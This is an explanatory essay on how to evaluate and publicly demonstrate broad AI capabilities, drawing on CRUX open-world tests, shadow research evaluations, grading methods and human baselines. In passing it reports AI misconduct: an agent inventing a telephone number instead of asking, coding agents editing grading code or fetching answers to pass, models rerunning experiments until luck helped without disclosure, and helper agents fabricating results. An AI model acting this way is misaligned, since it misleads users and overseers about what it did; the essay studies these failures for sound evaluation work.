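Kapoor and colleagues applied such rules to a real job in an experiment from April 2026, the first in a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In their method, which they call open-world evaluation, researchers give a system a long, realistic task once or a few times and judge it mainly by closely reading what it did. People may step in when the system meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser are earlier examples of this kind of evaluation.

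The agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Other tests already cover programming, so Kapoor and colleagues were more interested in the paperwork: security certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance questionnaires and a review by Apple's staff. The run would succeed if the app appeared in the store. As a second measure, they counted the interventions and separated the unavoidable ones from those caused by the agent's failings.

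The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with most of the scaffold's settings unchanged. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Gmail, Apple and the code-hosting site GitHub, and a team member checked on it once a day. Setup took about eight hours of work and $50.

Kapoor and colleagues also told the agent that it was being tested and that they would judge it on unnecessary requests for help. They did so because recent models increasingly notice tests anyway, and because an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. The second reason holds for tests of ability, but not for tests of whether a model behaves well when it thinks nobody is looking.

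Two dry runs exposed faults in the scaffold. Both stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers with test apps. In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

The agent needed five interventions, and Kapoor and colleagues blame four of them on Apple's rules or the equipment. Apple's software stops programs from approving two-factor logins, a person had to approve the app's release, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. The fifth intervention was avoidable. The agent lost track of login details the team had already given it, and a team member suggested reusing them. The agent then found a stored key in the expected place and continued. The team says that blaming the crash on the equipment was a judgement call. OpenClaw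 is half of the system under test, so a stricter reader could count two avoidable interventions.

The agent also made up a telephone number on Apple's form, entering one reserved for use in fiction instead of asking the team for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team found the fake number only when it later reviewed the logs. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their own instructions encouraged this, because they had said they would judge the agent on its requests for help, and inventing a number avoided a request. A demonstrator who counts requests for help should therefore announce that inventing a fact will count as a worse fault than asking a question.

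The whole run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. The team had set the agent to check every five minutes, which comes to nearly 2,900 checks in ten days. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its daily notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A demonstrator should publish both totals, because $1,000 makes the job look expensive and $25 leaves out the waiting and the set-up.

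Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's security team about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. They also released the agent's logs so that outsiders could check their account and look for things the researchers had missed.

The run supports the claim that this model in this scaffold can get a simple app through Apple's review, which it did once with one piece of avoidable help. That is enough to justify the warning to Apple, since spammers don't need a high success rate. Even if only one submission in ten got through, at $25 a try each published app would cost $250, plus the cost of checking for replies.

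One successful run is very weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Treated as a fair sample, it rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run didn't show how the agent would respond to one. Their approval was also a weak test of quality, since the app has a sound switch that does nothing and its picture in the store has visible formatting errors. The experiment covers only one task, so it provides little evidence of breadth.

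### Dry runs and rehearsals

A dry run tests the equipment by checking whether the logins work, the log records everything, the scaffold keeps running through a long job and the graders can open the files. A private rehearsal, in which the system attempts the actual tasks, misleads the audience if the demonstrators use it to choose which tasks or which attempt to show.

The two can be hard to tell apart. The App Store dry runs used the real task but stopped before submission and review, the steps the team most wanted to test. Even if a system starts fresh each time, the people who write its instructions learn from every practice run.

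Kirgis and colleagues went further in their research test and disclosed it. They ran pilots on the same two research questions, tried models from two companies, kept the model that worked best and added instructions to counter the failures they had seen. Practice on the real tasks improves results, so if the agents had written excellent papers, a sceptic could fairly have credited some of that success to the tuning. But both papers earned clear rejections, and the tuning makes that result more convincing because the agents failed even with its help.

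Demonstrators can avoid the problem by using spare tasks from the same families for their dry runs. They should then freeze the system and hold the public draw. An outsider should keep the full list of tasks until the draw so that the team can't rehearse every task on it.

Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose their pilot history, including how many versions of the instructions they tried, which models they tested and whether the results shaped the final plan. Changes that depend on a pilot are acceptable if the researchers wrote the rule beforehand, for example "if accuracy is above 90%, we will use harder questions". A dishonest team could still experiment in private and register only the version that worked. Vaccaro replies that a written record makes lying riskier, but this protection is modest. Drawing tasks from a sealed list is stronger because the team can't rehearse them.

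### Second tries and outside help

Showing only the best of several attempts misleads viewers as much as hand-picking the tasks does. A system that solves a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The table gives this chance for other cases.

| Success rate on a single try | Three tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% |
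| 50% | 88% | Over 99% |

Suppose a system succeeds on 20% of its tries at each of ten tasks. A team that gives it ten private tries per task and shows the best one can expect to show about nine successes. With one try per task, the team would expect two.

Giving a system ten tries at each task is fair if the team announces it. Evaluators call the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in ten tries its pass@10, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing such figures, or the success rate per dollar, beside a best-case result. If a computer can easily pick out the good attempt, as a proof-checker can, pass@10 is close to what a user would get. Someone who wants a tax return done has no such checker, so the single-try rate matters more to them.

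The rules should also cover restarts. A run can be restarted after a power cut, but not because its first hour looked unpromising. The abandoned run should stay on the published list, with the reason for the restart beside it.

Permitted help should remove obstacles without revealing anything about how to do the task. For example, the team may type in a login code but may not say "look in the folder again", because that is a hint. The team should record the time, exact words and reason for every intervention, even those that seem trivial.

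Extra time is a form of help too. When the agents in the research test reached their deadline with drafts that their own AI reviewer had rated a "weak reject", Kirgis and colleagues gave them another 24 hours and asked for a more readable rewrite. They wanted to see the best the agents could do, and such help is reasonable for that purpose as long as the report mentions it. In a test of typical performance, extending only the struggling runs would inflate the success rate.

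### What the logs reveal

Outsiders can check whether most of these rules were followed only if they can see what happened during the run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a complete log into three parts. The inputs are everything the agent received, including the task, the scaffold's settings and any hidden instructions from the model's provider. The execution is each step the agent took, with its reasoning, tool use and any error messages. The outputs are the finished work and the grading, including the grader's instructions and decision.

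Kirgis and colleagues collected many examples of successes that looked like skill from the final answers alone, but looked different once someone read the log. In some cybersecurity tests, agents were supposed to uncover secret strings by hacking but found them in online blog posts. Web-browsing agents went to the page where the test's data was stored. Some coding agents looked up later versions of a program, which already contained the repair they were meant to write, and others changed the grading code so that it reported success.

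Reading the logs can also reveal that a system is better than its score. On some tests, tool-use errors contributed to more than half of the failures. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks understated the result of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Reading logs is therefore in demonstrators' own interest, but they should look as hard for undeserved successes as for undeserved failures.

Readers can find hidden help in the log, such as a hint in the instructions, a file that contains half the solution or a message from the operator. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a CRUX research run in which the agent received 57 messages from its human operator, whose job was to solve practical problems without steering the research. The messages may all have been innocent, but readers need to see them to judge.

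No reading of a long log is complete. The agents in that run produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read them all. Some logs are more than ten times as long. Important events can also be days apart, so a line from the first day may make sense only when read together with one from the fourth.

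Evaluators therefore use other AI models to help them read. *Transect*, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute, divides a run into phases, labels them with the help of AI models and links each label to the passage that supports it. Pilditch and colleagues warn that the labels can be wrong and that the choice of model and categories can affect what the reader finds. If several AI readers agree, the label is stable, but they may all have made the same mistake. A person should check the most important passages and a random sample of the rest.

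Reviewing a run afterwards is also too late to prevent harm. In another project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch the first during the run and raise an alarm if something goes wrong. This is well worth the extra effort whenever a demonstration can reach real people.

Publishing the logs lets more people search them, but it can also expose secrets and unpublished work. One agent in the research test saved an access token, a kind of password, among its project files. Kirgis and colleagues held back the logs for one research question because the original paper was not yet public. Demonstrators should remove secrets and personal details and say what kinds of material they removed. They could also send an outsider a copy of each log during the run, which would make it much harder to lose the record of a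 bad attempt.

### The case for messy tests

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses of open-world evaluations. Nobody can repeat one exactly, and two groups that run nominally the same test may get results that can't be compared. The judges need expertise and a lot of time. Because people may intervene, it can be hard to tell how much of the achievement is due to the agent.

Such tests also rank systems poorly, because luck can easily outweigh a real difference. Suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%. If each gets one run, the better agent succeeds while the other fails in only 36% of cases. The worse agent comes out ahead in 16%, and they tie in the other 48%.

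The conditions of a task also change over time. Apple may revise its forms, and more advice appears online that a later agent can look up. Published logs add to that advice, so a team that releases them should not expect the same task to be a fresh test next year.

The method's defenders first argue that it can test jobs a benchmark can't include. Three hundred runs of the App Store task at $1,000 each would cost $300,000 and burden Apple's reviewers with breathing apps. A convincing imitation of the App Store would avoid that, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that building an elaborate imitation can take more work than using the real thing. Mistakes are also easier to fix in a single long task. Benchmark makers usually have to release a new version, which can take months and makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. A team running one long task can fix the fault after a dry run,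 or step in and record that it did.

The method also reveals behavior that nobody thought to test. A benchmark designer is unlikely to have written a question about whether an agent will invent a telephone number or cut its own running costs.

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every earlier open-world test they surveyed lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs or a report of cost alongside ability. A team can supply all four without making the task less realistic. For a claim of broad ability, one or two open-world tasks work best beside a larger set of short ones. The short tasks provide the success rate, and the open-world tasks show how the system copes when a form requires something that wasn't in the system's instructions.

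## Grading the results and comparing them with people

Demonstrators can decide which runs succeeded by writing a program that checks each result, asking a language model to judge it, paying professionals to compare it with a person's work, submitting it to an institution such as a conference, or giving it to people who have already worked on the same problem. A broad demonstration will usually need at least two of these methods, because a program that checks arithmetic can't grade a wedding speech. The costs in the table are rough.

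| Method | Cost per result | Typical error | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Almost nothing to run, but hours or days to write | Passes work that meets the test without doing the job | Sums, data entry, code, formal proofs |
| Language model | Cents to a few dollars | Passes plausible work that contains a serious fault | Large numbers of written results, if people recheck a sample |
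| Blind comparison by professionals | An hour or more of each grader's time | Graders disagree, or recognise the AI's style | Reports, designs and other everyday professional work |
| Outside institution | Small fees, and days or months of waiting | Accepts or rejects partly by luck | Work with a real gatekeeper, such as apps and research papers |
| People who know the exact problem | Days of a specialist's time | Graders prefer their own approach | Long, open-ended projects |

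### Automatic checks

An automatic check applies the same rule to every result, which makes it the best choice when a task has one right answer. Such tasks can still be very hard. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes 50 unpublished physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

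The main danger is that the check leaves out a requirement everyone took for granted. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a story from the computer scientist Ion Stoica about a coding agent that made a simple database six times faster. The new version passed the tests, but it had stopped storing data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one on request. Random test values would have exposed this.

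Faulty grading software can also make a system look worse than it is. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined why a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised scaffold by 13 points on the database tasks in an airline customer-service test. The general agent often ended its conversations without starting the grader, so the software recorded about half of its runs as failures without grading them. The gap closed once Liu graded those runs by the test's own rule. In another case, a program misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without showing an error.

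Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader graded. Demonstrators can also test a grader before the first run by giving it a few results they know to be good and a few they have deliberately spoiled.

### A language model as grader

Language models can grade work that no simple rule can mark, such as an essay or a project plan, and they are getting better at it fast. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured what share of the known errors in policy research papers could be found by models. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About 18 months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in the part of the test with one error at a time. Over the past year, the lowest price of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90.

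Finding errors when asked to look for them is easier than deciding whether a whole job went well. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations and had a model judge the transcripts. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. The benchmark scores a conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one. In 11 conversations the agent made a forbidden change to the database, and the judge passed at least ten of them. A stronger judge passed six. A simple program that compared the expected changes with the actual ones caught all 11.

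Asking that judge five times and taking a vote would barely have helped, because it kept making the same mistakes. It makes more sense to have a program check the facts, such as whether the refund went out, and to use the model only to judge things like tone and clarity.

Two model graders may also have different standards. For *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder each reviewed the same five AI-written papers twice. Gemini's scores averaged 5.4 out of 10 and Muse's averaged 4.1. With a pass mark of 5, the papers would have passed every Gemini review and failed at least half of the Muse reviews. But both models rated the papers high for correctness and low for novelty, generality and clarity.

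A grader's mistakes can distort a comparison between task families. Suppose a model wrongly passes 30% of bad results and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. If the true success rate is *p*, the grader will report

*r* = 0.95*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*)

A family with a true rate of 80% gets a reported rate of 82%, which is nearly right, but a 50% family gets 62.5% and a 20% family gets 43%. The grader therefore overstates the system's performance most where the system is weakest, which is where the audience of a broad demonstration needs accurate figures.

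The team can correct for this by having people regrade a random sample of the good and bad results. The sample gives an estimate of both error rates, and rearranging the formula gives *p* = (*r* − 0.30) / 0.65. A sample of ten is too small to estimate these rates reliably. In a demonstration with 60 tasks, it may be simpler for people to grade everything.

### Blind comparison by professionals

GDPval uses blind comparison. For 220 of its tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals from the relevant occupation to compare a model's work with another professional's. The graders saw the request, its reference files and the unlabelled work, and judged which was better or whether the two were equally good. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

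Removing the labels prevents open prejudice for or against AI, but graders may still recognise a model's prose or slide design. Demonstrators should remove hidden author information from the files and give all the work the same layout. They should also ask graders to guess which piece came from the AI. If the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding worked, but if they are right 90% of the time, demonstrators should tell the audience that graders could usually identify the AI's work.

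How ties are counted can change the headline result. OpenAI's figures for GDPval, including the 70.9% for GPT-5.2, count ties as well as wins. Suppose a system wins 40% of comparisons, ties 25% and loses 35%. Its makers can truthfully report that it "matched or beat professionals" 65% of the time, even though it beat them only 40% of the time. Demonstrators should publish the win, tie and loss rates.

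Work can win a comparison and still not be good enough, since both pieces may be poor. Graders should therefore also say whether they would accept the result unchanged, which is the test in the office-work claim from the first section.

Patwardhan and colleagues also built a model grader for the same comparisons. It agreed with the human graders about 66% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other about 71% of the time. The model was nearly as good as a second professional at predicting the first one's verdict, but this was a low standard because the professionals disagreed so often. Random errors in the model's grades would mostly cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but a consistent bias, such as one toward longer reports, would remain however many tasks there were.

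Evaluators can also turn such comparisons into chess-style ratings, which are easy to misread. The ratings depend on which other models are in the comparison and how the evaluator runs it, so numbers from different versions aren't on the same scale. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1932 on its version of GDPval in June, while the leader in its latest ranking has 1866, even though the best models did not get worse in between.

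Some qualities may be too vague to grade. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. PhD candidates and AI models then compared the proposals blind with condensed versions of papers by the political scientist James Snyder. These graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred those of almost every leading model released since January 2026. On the importance of the question, they still preferred Snyder's papers to most models' proposals.

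The result for research design is much easier to trust than the result for question quality, because the human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that models may not yet have learned what makes a political question important, or that question quality may not be a meaningful concept in this field, but their data don't show which explanation is right.

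Demonstrators can look for this problem by having two people grade the same results and measuring how much they agree beyond chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, *κ* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. If two graders each accept 80% of results at random, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. An observed agreement of 76% would then give a *κ* of only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If *κ* is near zero for some quality, such as "originality", the demonstrators should not make claims about that quality.

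### Acceptance by an outside institution

An institution's approval is useful evidence because the institution did not design the demonstration and usually has no stake in the result. Apple's approval of the breathing app is a good example, but it also shows the method's weakness, because the app had a switch that didn't work and an invented telephone number.

Peer review of research papers is more demanding but depends a lot on luck. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which in 2014 and 2021 sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI can also produce papers cheaply, so a company could submit dozens and announce only the one that got in. The company Sakana AI was more open about its AI Scientist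 system. It reported that it had submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop in 2025, that one scored above the acceptance threshold, and that the team withdrew it by prior agreement with the organisers.

This kind of grading is most useful when approval is part of the claim, as in "this system can get an app into the App Store". Demonstrators should ask the institution first if they can, because its reviewers are often unpaid.

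### The shadow evaluations

For their shadow evaluations, first released in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues replaced busy conference reviewers with people who had spent months on the same questions. The two questions came from NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

The first question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to build an alarm that tells users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The authors wrote up the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

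Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for graphics processors, its own virtual computer and open access to the web. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had to produce a paper fit for a top AI conference. The original papers' lead authors, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, then graded the results on a conference review form.

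| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Nguyen objected that the agent had tried a few possible warning signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Africa found the choice of experiments bizarre and the writing so hedged that it was often unclear what the agent had done.

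The engineering was much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing folder, one agent found the cause and fixed it. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who recognised the agents' first ideas as similar to their own early approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant cheating in the logs. The main agent caught all five cases in which helper agents misreported or made up results.

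Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs to find out why agents so capable at engineering had written such poor papers. They identified five failings.

The agents had poor judgement about what counts as publishable research. They tested their best ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped the ideas when the results were weak, and then presented those results as findings.

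The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination. An AI reviewer built into the scaffold read their drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims until the paper was defensible but dull. When one outside AI reviewer gave a more favorable review than the others, both agents gave it too much weight.

Dead ends were another difficulty. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and did not change course in the 110 hours left before its original deadline.

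The agents also managed their resources badly. Buntz (2026) reports in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* that they spent $1,130 and $1,235. One agent announced that it had finished seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread. One agent never used the paid review it had been told to get.

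These labels involve some interpretation, and the study's coauthors disagree about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. Two papers are also a very small sample. Two failures rule out only success rates above 78% at 95% confidence, even if the papers are treated as random draws. The logs are stronger evidence than the count because they show the same mistakes repeatedly in both runs.

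### Was it the scaffold, or the graders?

A poor scaffold could have held the agents back. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the accuracy-alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent was clearly better at finding and using data that had changed in the real world. Otherwise it repeated nearly all the failings, although it overspent instead of underspending. The repeat makes it less likely that the scaffold caused the failings, but it covered only one of the two questions, and the team had spent less time adapting Codex.

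The graders are the other possible source of error. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have marked down papers that took a different approach. They were also coauthors of the shadow study, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of its core team, co-wrote one of the original papers. None of this proves bias, but an outsider could reasonably ask for a second opinion.

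Some evidence does not depend on the graders. Anyone can check whether a paper meets the page limit, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints. Their agreement is weaker evidence because, as Kirgis and colleagues admit, both papers deserved rejection. Without a good paper for comparison, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

A future team could fix much of this by hiring one more specialist for each question. That person would grade the AI's paper and a draft by human researchers on the same form, with names removed from both. The original authors can't grade blind because they would recognise their own work. Kapoor and Narayanan also want people who disagree with them to join the core team.

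### What newer models can do

The shadow evaluations tested models that are no longer the best available. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat them with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5, but they don't appear to have published another round by early December 2026. Two related tests from October give mixed evidence.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the paper's technique, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number, and neither properly disclosed it. This behaviour was worse than what Kirgis and colleagues saw, and it is a good reason for graders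 to check a result against the log before they judge it.

Owen and Bye also tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which still fell short of the paper. But these models had probably seen the paper in training, so the test no longer measured whether they could invent the technique. Any shadow evaluation eventually has this problem, because its questions stop being new once the original papers are public.

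*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. A model designs experiments on a fixed problem and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human experts and needed less than half as much computing to reach their score. The 95% range for this computing advantage is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

The two tests don't contradict each other. In TasteVal, the model is given a problem and a score to improve, and another agent does the programming, whereas an agent in a shadow evaluation has to decide what would count as an answer and then write it up. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models that failed. It would probably do better than Opus 4.8 in a shadow evaluation, but how much better is unknown.

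### Building a human baseline

A score means little to an audience that doesn't know how hard the tasks were. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that a system scoring 80% may be poor if the tasks were trivial. A human baseline, the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks under comparable conditions, gives viewers a scale they understand. But Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 such baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and found that the methods were generally neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons with AI. Their checklist for baselines runs from choosing and recruiting people to analysing and reporting the results.

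The most important decision is whom to compare the system with. If a system answers 60% of questions about contracts correctly, while average adults answer 30% and lawyers 85%, it does better than average adults but worse than lawyers.

Choosing whom to compare the system with is harder when the demonstration is broad, because the people can be specialists or generalists. Suppose the demonstration covers 20 kinds of office work. If a different specialist does each kind, the system is compared with a team of 20, which no single person could match either. If the same person attempts all 20, the system is compared with a generalist. A system that succeeds on 70% of tasks of every kind might lose to every specialist and still beat every generalist by a wide margin. Specialists are the right comparison for an employer who might replace them, and generalists are the right comparison for a claim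 that the system is as versatile as a person. Demonstrators should choose before the runs and put the choice in the headline, for example "compared with accountants on accounting and designers on design".

A human baseline depends on how many people attempt each task and how their scores are combined. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, at least two for each, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. If three people attempt a task, the best of them will on average be better than 75% of comparable experts. This high bar makes Opus 5.5's win more impressive. To measure how a typical expert does, however, the team needs the average of all the attempts. With nine people whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that average has a standard error of 5 points.

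Pay affects how hard people try. People may work slowly if they are paid by the hour and rush if they are paid a flat fee, so a reasonable compromise is a flat fee with a bonus for work that meets the standard. The team should also count quitting as a failure. If six of ten people finish a task correctly and the other four quit, the success rate is 60%, not 100%.

The people should get the same instructions, files and web access as the system, along with the software they normally use and a practice task. Deciding whether to let them use AI is harder. A ban may make them work in a way they gave up years ago, but if AI is allowed, the baseline measures a person and a chatbot together. Demonstrators should normally ban AI, because most viewers will assume that "human" means unaided, and they should disclose the ban.

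Equal time limits can be unfair, because a system may finish in minutes what takes a person a day. It is better to give both enough time to finish and publish how long each took and what it cost. Opus 5.5's runs in TasteVal cost about a thirtieth of what the experts' work cost on average, which could matter more to an employer than a small difference in quality. The same graders should mark all the work, with the people's and the system's mixed together and unlabelled.

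Grading AI work against a workplace standard is cheaper than comparing it with people's work, but it doesn't show whether people would do better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. People fall short of such standards too, so a team that uses one should mix some of its staff's ordinary work in with the models' work to find out how often people meet it.

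### One number or a profile

Demonstrators will want to combine the scores from all the task families, but the formula they use can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system scores 90 in nine task families and 10 in the tenth. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 82. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 72. The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is 50, and the minimum is 10.

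All four belong to one family of formulas, the power means:

*M* = ((*x*₁^*q* + … + *x*ₙ^*q*) / *n*)^(1/*q*)

Setting *q* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the limit as *q* approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as *q* falls towards minus infinity. A lower *q* gives more weight to the weakest areas. The table shows how much each measure would rise with a ten-point improvement in different areas.

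| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine areas at 90, one at 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 | 10 |
| One strong area rises to 100 | 83 | 73 | 50 | 10 |
| The weak area rises to 20 | 83 | 77 | 67 | 20 |

The arithmetic mean rises by the same amount whether a company improves a strong area or a weak one by a given number of points, so the company can get a better headline by improving what already works. The harmonic mean barely rises until the company improves the weak area, so it is a better summary of breadth if the claim is that the system can do everything on the list.

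The stricter formulas (the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum) all give zero if the score in any one area is zero. Under any of them, GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories would have cut its overall score in *A Definition of AGI* from 57% to 0%, the same as a system that can't do anything. With only a few tasks per area, the minimum also depends heavily on luck.

An average can also hide failure within a single task. On Epoch's tasks, the best models' results met an average of 65% of the requirements, but Hong and colleagues report that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. One mistake like that can make a result useless even if it meets most of its requirements.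 If a system's mistakes are independent and it meets each of 20 requirements 95% of the time, it will meet all 20 in only 36% of its results. Demonstrators should always publish the share of results that people would accept.

Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing solved tasks is sensible for a test meant to track what AI still can't do, but it lowers the average score. A demonstration of breadth should keep the chart-making task and count it as a success.

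Someone deciding whether to hand bookkeeping over to an AI needs its score for bookkeeping. A profile gives one score per task family, with the human baseline beside it. A single overall number lacks this detail, but it is easy to remember and to compare from year to year, and Zhu found that one general index captures most of the differences between models.

If the demonstration also needs a headline, the best one is probably a count of the kinds of work in which the system met a standard fixed in advance, such as "it met the standard in 17 of 20 kinds of work and failed at floor plans, transcription and bookkeeping". That is nearly as short as "it scored 82" and much more useful to readers interested in a particular kind of work, such as bookkeepers.

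## Presenting the demonstration to the public

Carefully graded results can still mislead if the audience sees only the best ten minutes of the demonstration. The format of a presentation determines what viewers can check for themselves.

In 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude playing Pokémon, a series of games about exploring a world and training creatures to fight. The stream showed every move live, including days of failure. When Anthropic launched a newer model, Claude Fable 5, in 2026, it released a 52-second time-lapse of a complete game. Outsiders could learn far more from the stream, even though the newer model is a much better player.

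### What each format lets viewers check

| Format | What a viewer can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Edited video | Very little beyond the finished result | Failed attempts, cuts, delays and the real instructions |
| Live event | That the system produced the result there and then | Rehearsals, and how the organisers chose the tasks |
| Continuous stream | Each success and failure, and how long it took | Hidden instructions, and changes to the scaffold between runs |
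| Hands-on trial | The system's answer to the viewer's own question | Everyone else's results |
| Tasks proposed by the audience | That the demonstrators did not write the tasks | Which proposals the organisers turned down |
| Private briefing | Whatever the guests think to ask about | Nearly everything, from people outside the room |

An edited video is the easiest format to watch but the hardest to check. According to Anthropic's video caption, Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed using only raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze complains that the company published no code, step count, cost or number of attempts. qingze therefore built a minimal scaffold that gave the model only a screenshot and its own notes at each turn, and released all the logs. Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges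 after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. qingze estimates that a full game at that pace would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars.

That makes Anthropic's claim believable, although qingze had to guess at the company's set-up and tested only the start of the game. But the logs also showed that the model already knew the game. It wrote down the details of an errand 141 turns before the game gave it the parcel to deliver, despite instructions not to rely on memory. People who watch the time-lapse will probably assume the model worked everything out from the screen. An uncut recording with the model's notes beside it would show them how much it was remembering.

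A live event prevents organisers from editing out failures, but it also encourages them to choose tasks the system rarely fails. A system that succeeds 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of completing five tasks in a row. For a 90% chance of no failures, the organisers need tasks that the system completes about 98% of the time. They can avoid this pressure by telling the audience at the start that they expect the system to fail about one task in five.

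Hands-on trials are persuasive because people ask their own questions. But each person sees only a few answers, and the strangest answers spread furthest online. Organisers should record every attempt and display a running total for each kind of task.

Results on tasks proposed by the audience may understate how well the system does ordinary work, because people like to propose tasks designed to trick it. The organisers can publish all the proposals, give a reason for each one they reject, choose at random from the rest, and report these results separately from those of the main tasks.

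### Claude Plays Pokémon

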